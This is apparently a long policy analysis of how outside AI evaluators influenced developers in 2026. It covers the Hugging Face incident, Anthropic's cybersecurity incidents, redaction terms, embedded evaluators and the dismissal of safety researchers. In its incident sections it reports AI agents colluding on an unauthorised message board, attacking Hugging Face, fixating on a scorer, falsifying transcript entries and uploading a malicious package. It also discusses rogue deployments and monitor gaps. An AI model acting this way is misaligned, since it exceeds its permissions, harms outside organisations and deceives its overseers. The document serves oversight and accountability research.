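OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. It names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so it is compatible with METR's account, but the difference in emphasis matters for prevention. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive METR describes, but rewarding models for reporting that a task is impossible might have. OpenAI says it is expanding that kind of training.

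Someone who read only OpenAI's post could also easily overestimate how often the agents held back. OpenAI quoted several that refused to take part. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did. In the full set of transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

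### What METR could not check

OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it, so METR could not run it. The investigators couldn't test, for example, whether the model would have behaved differently with a clearer instruction to stop. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. For the period before July 6, they saw only one transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

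There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. METR caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR might have missed subtler ones.

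OpenAI admitted that one of its internal teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. METR could not establish who had known what, because its agreement did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

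The explanations of how the behaviour arose also come from OpenAI. The company reported that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes that agents began communicating without permission because other training had taught models to work in groups. Both explanations are plausible, but METR could not test them because it had no training data.

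### OpenAI's changes before and after the report

OpenAI announced most of its changes before METR's report appeared on August 26, or on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | METR and Redwood's investigation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 19–21 | Not yet agreed | Begins stopping the test runs; discloses its involvement |
| July 29–August 13 | Two visits; four drafts go to OpenAI | Comments on the drafts; collects more transcripts |
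| August 15–19 | Third visit; a fifth draft goes to OpenAI | Announces a training pause and a revision of its safety rules (August 18) |
| August 26 | Publication | Publishes its own report, wider monitoring and new rules for responding to incidents |
| August 28 | Finished | Restarts its largest planned training run |

The August 18 announcement, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, concerned a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models OpenAI planned to release. The published report cannot have caused this, but the drafts could have contributed, since OpenAI had received four by then. However, the drafts described behaviour OpenAI was also investigating itself. OpenAI presented its stronger safeguards as a response to the incident and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model.

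The wider monitoring has several possible causes too. OpenAI now requires it for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI had strong evidence of its own for this change. It calculated that its current monitors, if they had been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood's separate review of the monitoring system, which ended on August 11, had also exposed gaps in coverage. That review is more likely to have contributed to the change than the incident investigation is.

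METR's investigation most clearly affected how much evidence was available. OpenAI assembled the nearly complete set of transcripts after METR objected that the earlier set was too small, and METR says its work partly informed OpenAI's own report. The outside investigation therefore probably helped OpenAI understand the attack better, which could lead to better safeguards even if nobody can trace a particular safeguard to METR.

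Little that happened after August 26 can be traced to the publication. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused training again in September in response to a new incident, and by then government inquiries gave it further reasons to be careful.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, the company published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some it should have included.

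Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

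This is good evidence of influence. Anthropic had completed its search and published the results, and had no obvious reason to return to those files so soon except that METR was going to read them. Preparing the records for METR led Anthropic to find the fourth incident itself, and it volunteered that its first search had been incomplete.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet, and Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September 9 the company thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote.

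Its staff had replayed parts of the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, but the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models.

Anthropic credits this revision to its own further analysis. An outsider might have questioned the original explanation sooner, especially since it was more comfortable for the company. METR still has plenty to examine, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

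METR's terms with Anthropic are much broader than its terms with OpenAI were. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a wider pattern, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

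METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. On October 23 its list of assessments included no report on the incidents, although the list was also missing a review from three days earlier. In November The Indian Express described the investigation as separate from METR's newly published work on the speed of Anthropic's research. Until the findings appear, the fourth incident is the main result outsiders can credit to METR's involvement.

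### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, but it is not a regulator and cannot force anyone to follow them. By its own count, it has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and recipients have adopted more than 80% of them.

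The adoption rate probably overstates the board's influence, because the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable and some recipients would have made the change anyway. Adoption can also take more than a decade. In July 1996, fuel vapour exploded in a tank of TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the board recommended measures to prevent flammable vapour in aircraft tanks. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not issue its final rule until 2008. AI developers replace their models every few months, so most advice about a particular model would be useless after such a delay.

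Even so, the board has several advantages over METR, beginning with its legal power to obtain evidence. Airlines must report accidents immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The board can enter the site, take the flight recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute their expertise, but the board runs the investigation and determines the cause without them.

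METR needed OpenAI's permission for all of this, and it will need permission again after the next incident. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about offending an airline, because the airline cannot refuse the next investigation.

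The board also tracks responses to its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Manufacturers and other private recipients have no such general duty, but the board publishes its recommendations and the replies in a searchable database. It labels each recommendation by whether it considers the response acceptable, so anyone can see which ones a company has ignored.

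After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote the list of remedies itself, and METR's agreement gave METR no role in checking whether the company carried them out. If developers agreed to let METR make recommendations, it could copy this part of the NTSB's system without a new law by numbering its recommendations, asking for written replies and keeping the results public. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss came close to this, as it led to a published list of accepted and rejected recommendations.

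Finally, the FAA can turn the board's advice into a binding order to everyone who operates a certain type of aircraft. No American agency has comparable power to make every AI developer adopt a safeguard after one company's accident. Anthropic learned from the Hugging Face attack because it chose to search its own records, and other developers were free not to.

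## Publishing findings, and who controls the text

When an evaluator reports a finding privately, a few engineers and managers decide what to do about it, and if they do nothing, nobody outside the company knows. Publication brings in people who are harder to ignore. Journalists ask for comment, customers ask whether the fault affects what they bought, job candidates bring it up in interviews, and employees who were already worried can cite it in meetings. Staying silent or taking months over a repair then harms the company.

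How much pressure a finding puts on a developer depends on what the evaluator publishes. Suppose the evaluator finds that a safety filter misses 12% of dangerous requests. If it attributes the filter only to "a leading developer", each developer can hope that readers suspect another one. If it names the company but gives no results for others, the company can reply that 12% is normal. That reply fails if the evaluator also shows that two competitors' filters miss only 2%. The company can still dispute the test, but this is harder if the evaluator has published enough detail for others to repeat it.

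Anyone who tests a product already on sale can usually publish all of their findings. An evaluator who works inside a company has normally signed an agreement about what it may disclose, and it may also want the company to invite it back.

### Gender Shades

The best comparative evidence that publication changes companies' behaviour is from 2017 and 2018 and concerns facial analysis, a much simpler technology than today's language models. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They used the versions sold to customers, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), named the three suppliers as Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++.

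Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a system could score well on them even if it often failed on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each by gender and skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and compared error rates across the four resulting groups.

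Overall, the three systems were right about 88% to 94% of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs. They added two suppliers that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

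| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error rate for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

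By then, all three named companies had released new versions, each of which had improved most for the group in which the audit had found the most errors. A general improvement in the software would not necessarily have followed that pattern. The two unnamed companies still had error rates similar to those the audit had found for the named companies.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison. If Amazon's error rate was already about 31% that year, the company made no progress without public criticism. If the rate was 60%, Amazon reduced it by almost as much as Megvii reduced its own. Kairos was also not far behind IBM. Of the 271 darker-skinned women in the collection, IBM's system misclassified about 46 and Kairos's about 61. The evidence of influence is therefore much stronger for Microsoft and Megvii than for IBM.

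Some of the work may also have started before publication. The researchers had sent the companies their results in advance, and when the study appeared in February 2018, IBM said it would release a better version that month. Seeing the results early could have prompted that version, or IBM could have been working on it anyway.

The companies also knew which test they had failed, so they could have improved their results on formal portraits of politicians without improving as much on ordinary photographs. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own collection of similar pictures, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Different photographs and settings could explain part of the gap, but customers who had only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

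Amazon disputed the findings. In January 2019 Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud-computing business, said the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, not facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He also said they had used an outdated version. Amazon had tried the current version on similar photographs and found no false matches at its recommended confidence setting.

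Wood was right to distinguish the two tasks, which matters for police forces because they mainly want to match faces. But the test Amazon reported measured matching, so it didn't address the criticism about gender. The researchers had also tested the version Amazon was selling in August, so an improvement in a later version would be consistent with their finding.

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. These were far larger changes than retraining a classifier. The audits had given campaigners numbers to cite, but the immediate cause was probably the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, since all three announcements came within one week while the protests were under way.

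*Gender Shades* also reported a fault that was unusually easy to act on. A company could collect more varied photographs, retrain its software and sell a better product. By contrast, nobody fully knows how to fix an AI model that conceals its mistakes, and an evaluator who warns that research is moving too fast is asking the company to give up something valuable.

### Company safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, publicly compares AI developers by giving each an overall grade in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades the companies on published information and their answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025 and C+ in December 2025. Over the same period, Google DeepMind rose from D+ to C, and Anthropic, which had the best score each time, rose from C to C+.

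Better grades do not show that the index caused the improvement. The companies were also preparing for new European rules and carrying out promises to governments. The index also changed, from 42 indicators in the first edition to 33 in the second. No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a particular practice because of its grade.

The July 2025 edition describes a change with a different cause. It credits OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but notes that OpenAI did so after press reports about restrictive terms in its agreements with employees. Those reports had exposed a specific practice that the company found hard to defend.

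A company can more easily dispute a grade that combines dozens of judgements. In the same month, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' risk management at 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute placed Meta below. Both rankings may be reasonable, since they measure different things, but a company that did badly in one can point to the other. Google DeepMind said the two ratings did not reflect all of its safety work.

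Ratings may still have effects that are hard to see. An employee who wants the company to publish a policy could win an internal argument by citing a poor grade, and the company would have no reason to say so publicly. The Future of Life Institute could make such effects easier to detect by recording each recommendation it makes to a company, the company's reply, and the date of any change.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

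METR's *Frontier Risk Report* used much better evidence than the ratings did, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information. In return, METR accepted terms that reduced the pressure its findings could create.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

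METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four. No company had the right to approve that text. METR sent them a draft one week before planned publication and made minor edits, but it told them explicitly that it was giving notice, not asking for permission. Under some of METR's earlier agreements, companies could approve the whole text.

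A company could also leave silently at any time until it had approved the use of its information. If five companies joined and the one with the weakest monitoring left after reading its private report, the published findings would cover only the four better companies, and readers couldn't know about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have kept such a withdrawal hidden from readers.

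Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers.

METR also held back by choice. It challenged relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR said openly that it made such decisions because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

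It is good practice for evaluators to leave out claims they cannot defend, but omitting comparisons between companies does more harm, because a company with poor safeguards then doesn't have to explain why its competitors do better. A customer who wants to buy from the safest supplier also learns little from a finding about four companies as a group.

These concessions may have been necessary. If METR had insisted on ranking the companies, some might not have taken part, and the public would have learned less about how they use AI internally. METR called the exercise an excellent step forward but wanted clearer standards for what future assessors and the public would see. A commenter on METR's summary was less hopeful, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

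### Who can cut what, and who can say so

A company can control an evaluator's text through the terms of their agreement. A right of approval lets the company block the whole publication. A redaction right lets it remove particular information, and the effect depends on what the agreement allows it to remove. The agreement may also prevent the evaluator from telling readers that anything is missing.

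A redaction that readers know about may do little harm. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025, its staff member Lucas Sato listed publicly what it had redacted:

- further details and specific wording of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1

According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust him on that, but they knew roughly what information was missing.

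METR and Redwood Research had less freedom to publish after they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. The public got only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. CNA reports that, unlike in some previous evaluations, the two nonprofits could not independently disclose those redactions.

OpenAI had good reasons to keep much of the internal report private, since a detailed description of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker or an AI agent that read it. But preventing that didn't require OpenAI to hide the fact that it had made redactions. If a company doesn't disclose redactions, readers can't tell whether a summary is vague because the evaluators wrote it that way or because the company removed the most troubling part. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

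A company can also influence a text by commenting on it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But changes of emphasis are harder to assess than deletions, because an evaluator can mark a missing paragraph but has no simple way to show readers that a worrying finding was moved off the first page.

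The terms did not become steadily better for evaluators during 2026:

| Work, with date of publication or agreement | The company's power over the text | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text | METR disclosed the approval |
| METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, August | OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR and Redwood described the redactions and OpenAI's influence on the editing |
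| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | METR disclosed that Anthropic had made no redactions |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 22 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research, November 5 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

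Evaluators and developers often made their agreements months before publication, so publication dates can be misleading. METR and Redwood finished the monitoring review in August. Jurkovic and colleagues had also agreed to their October review before Anthropic announced better terms, and they expected different terms in future.

Companies also don't always use the power they have over a text. Anthropic had more power over the October 20 review than over the November assessment, but it redacted only the assessment. The most likely reason is that METR had seen much more by November, including detailed data about how Anthropic builds its models. A company may want to withhold more from publication when an evaluator has seen more.

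### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5.

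Reuters reports that the companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that required an evaluator to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information.

Confidentiality clauses are normal in business, but commercially valuable information can also be necessary for judging risk. For instance, the details of a new training method might help a competitor and also explain why a model learned to deceive. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can remove that explanation without objecting to the evaluators' conclusions.

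Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The monitoring review was an exception to that practice, according to the terms METR and Redwood described a few days later.

Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It had told familiar evaluators that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together.

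A trial period is understandable if an inexperienced evaluator might accidentally reveal something dangerous, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. CNA reports that Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review. This may not change what SecureBio writes, but SecureBio knows that the company it is criticising will decide whether it gets better terms.

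Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. She thought the lack of standards gave companies leverage over what evaluators report.

METR proposed such standards for itself and others on October 14. It wanted developers to allow timely publication and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator could then tell readers whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. This would have prevented the silence about redactions in the monitoring review, but it would not entitle readers to see the evidence itself.

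The next day, Anthropic announced its three tiers of access, which let METR publish without approval, subject to narrowly defined redactions. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said it would openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

Anthropic's negotiating position seems to have softened by October 8, according to one person familiar with the talks. That was before Reuters published its account of the dispute or METR published its proposal, so neither publication caused this initial change. METR could have made the same requests in private. Amodei's September promise had also made strict editorial control embarrassing to defend. That same month, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions,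 including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

The evaluators therefore probably had some influence over their own terms, through the letter and in negotiations. Anthropic had publicly promised almost the same thing, which helped because the evaluators could ask the company to keep its word.

### What Anthropic removed in November

When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the key evidence behind them.

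Anthropic redacted a detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary, and thezvi reports that it also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is important for forecasting because METR's warning that progress could accelerate further rests partly on having found no significant bottleneck.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. Readers can see from the table which conclusions depend on missing evidence, but they cannot judge how good that evidence is. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst with the full report might have reached a different estimate.

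Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions on the day of publication. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would harm the company commercially and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat reports that he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

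The safety argument is serious. If AI is speeding up AI research in dangerous ways, a detailed account of the most effective methods could spread the danger to companies with weaker safeguards. The argument is most convincing for passages about methods, because a measurement of how fast something improved may reveal much less about how to achieve the improvement. Still, competitors can sometimes learn from results alone that an approach is worth trying.

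Both of McCandlish's reasons can apply to the same passage, which makes the decision to redact it hard to check. A company could sincerely invoke safety while removing something it mainly wants to keep from competitors. METR still said progress had roughly doubled, so the redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion, but they did make it harder for METR to persuade sceptics.

METR said that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to depend on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

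This objection is stronger for AI than for financial accounts. An accountant who keeps a client's records confidential can still apply rules that other accountants know. METR had to develop much of its method as it went along, and other researchers could improve it if they saw how METR got from the data to the conclusion. Cotra wrote before the November redactions, but they left outsiders in the position she had described.

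Zvi Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but he thought the redactions were worth accepting if METR could not have published without them. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would get the evidence to people outside the company without revealing it to competitors, but Congress would have to keep it confidential and find staff who could interpret it.

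A second evaluator could do part of this job without a subpoena. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026 Anthropic was cutting METR's own text, and no other outsider appears to have reviewed the cuts. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could have read the full report and told the public whether the missing evidence supported the estimate and whether Anthropic had cut more than necessary.

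McCandlish said the assessment began well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, while its newer agreement with METR allows only narrowly defined redactions. METR's first report under that agreement will show how much difference the narrower wording makes.

The redactions probably did little to weaken METR's influence on Anthropic's staff, who could read the full report. They mattered more for everyone else, because a competitor, customer or politician who doubts that AI research is accelerating can still say that METR has published only part of its case.

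### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research agreed more detailed rules with OpenAI for the embedded evaluation the company announced on November 16. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The first will examine whether training gave models incentives to subvert their developers. The second will cover evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion. Zvi reports that Apollo will describe its methods and list any questions it could not assess.

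OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The rule against redacting findings just for being unfavourable is useful, but it will be hard to enforce when those findings are also confidential. In such cases, Apollo's right to explain a redaction's effects is probably more useful.

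A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. This protects readers from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that may be critical of it. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and no document records this, OpenAI can decline to attest to it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

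## Working inside the company and talking to its staff

An evaluator who cannot publish what an engineer said can still act on it inside the company. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team will switch off a monitoring program for the first two weeks of the next training run because it slows the run down. No document mentions the plan, so the evaluator would never have asked about it. He raises it with the head of safety, who hadn't heard of it. Another engineer, who had argued for keeping the monitor on and lost, then points out that the outside evaluators are worried too. The run hasn't started, so the company can still keep the monitor on, though the run will take a few days longer.

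In this invented case, the evaluator learns what to ask, an employee gets an outsider's argument to use in an internal dispute, and the company hears the concern while the decision is still easy to change. There is decent evidence that talking to staff improves evaluators' questions, but the other two effects are mostly conjecture.

### Evidence and conjecture

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report included interviews with staff and helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. The 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring system also included staff interviews and found several new faults. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". The evaluators arranged these interviews, so the two reviews are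 only indirect evidence for the value of chance conversations.

Evidence that employees use evaluators' arguments to win internal disputes is harder to find. In March 2025, METR published a case for keeping AI reasoning legible, and an OpenAI researcher with the same concern could have cited it to a manager. No public record shows that anyone did, or that an outside argument settled a dispute of this kind at any developer. Any such record would probably be in private messages, so the lack of a public one is little evidence either way.

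Being present early in development may not be enough for an outside evaluator to prevent an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, correctly, that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But one of OpenAI's own teams noticed activity on the agents' message board weeks before the attack, and the attack still happened. An evaluator who talked to that team might have realised how serious the activity was, or might have heard nothing about it.

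### METR's desks at Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how a company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access" when he promised to match the plan.

Anthropic's main arrangement so far is with METR, which had six staff working at the company who received hardware and office space, as CNA reported in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned.

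The office space may matter more than it seems, because an employee with a doubt can walk over to an evaluator's desk without setting up a meeting or putting the question in writing. Anthropic has also encouraged staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, so they can assume most conversations are allowed, although they may still wonder what their manager will think.

It is too early to say whether this has changed any decisions. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report after the six began work, but it did not attribute either to the embedded team. Anthropic calls METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research a separate project. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have credited an embedded evaluator with a change to a model, a safeguard or a release.

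### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said that they had done so more than once, that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

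Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. By his account, nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months warning colleagues that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

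Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case seems different. She wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

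Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three in the same week and accused them of mishandling information. OpenAI's statement implies that the accusation partly concerned contact with an outside evaluation group. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was really why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has published no evidence of any breach. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers but accepts that the company could have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

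Both accounts could be partly true. A company may enforce a confidentiality rule strictly against employees it finds troublesome and overlook the same breach by others. To check this, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had not raised safety concerns.

According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Wang thought that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published figures showing whether OpenAI's staff talk to evaluators less than before.

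The fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who know exactly which disclosure got a colleague fired can avoid making the same one. If they know only that the firing had something to do with METR, their safest course is to avoid METR or answer its questions as briefly as possible. Evaluators would then lose the unprompted remarks that make working inside the company useful.

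The three seem to have seen this problem. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted it to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

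### What the law protects

American law protects employees who report certain dangers, but generally not if they report them to private evaluators. The most relevant law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

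The Act would therefore probably protect an OpenAI researcher who tells a manager about such a danger, but it does not clearly protect one who tells someone from METR, even if that person is working in OpenAI's office. An older California law on reporting suspected lawbreaking also mainly protects people who go to the government or to someone in authority at the company. Most American employers can otherwise dismiss staff without giving a reason.

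Korbak's account shows how these rules might apply. His conversations with METR may have had no special protection. The warnings he says he gave inside OpenAI might have been protected if he gave them to the right people and they concerned a danger serious enough to meet the Act's test. He would then have to show that they contributed to his dismissal. If he showed that, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Nothing public indicates whether he has brought such a claim.

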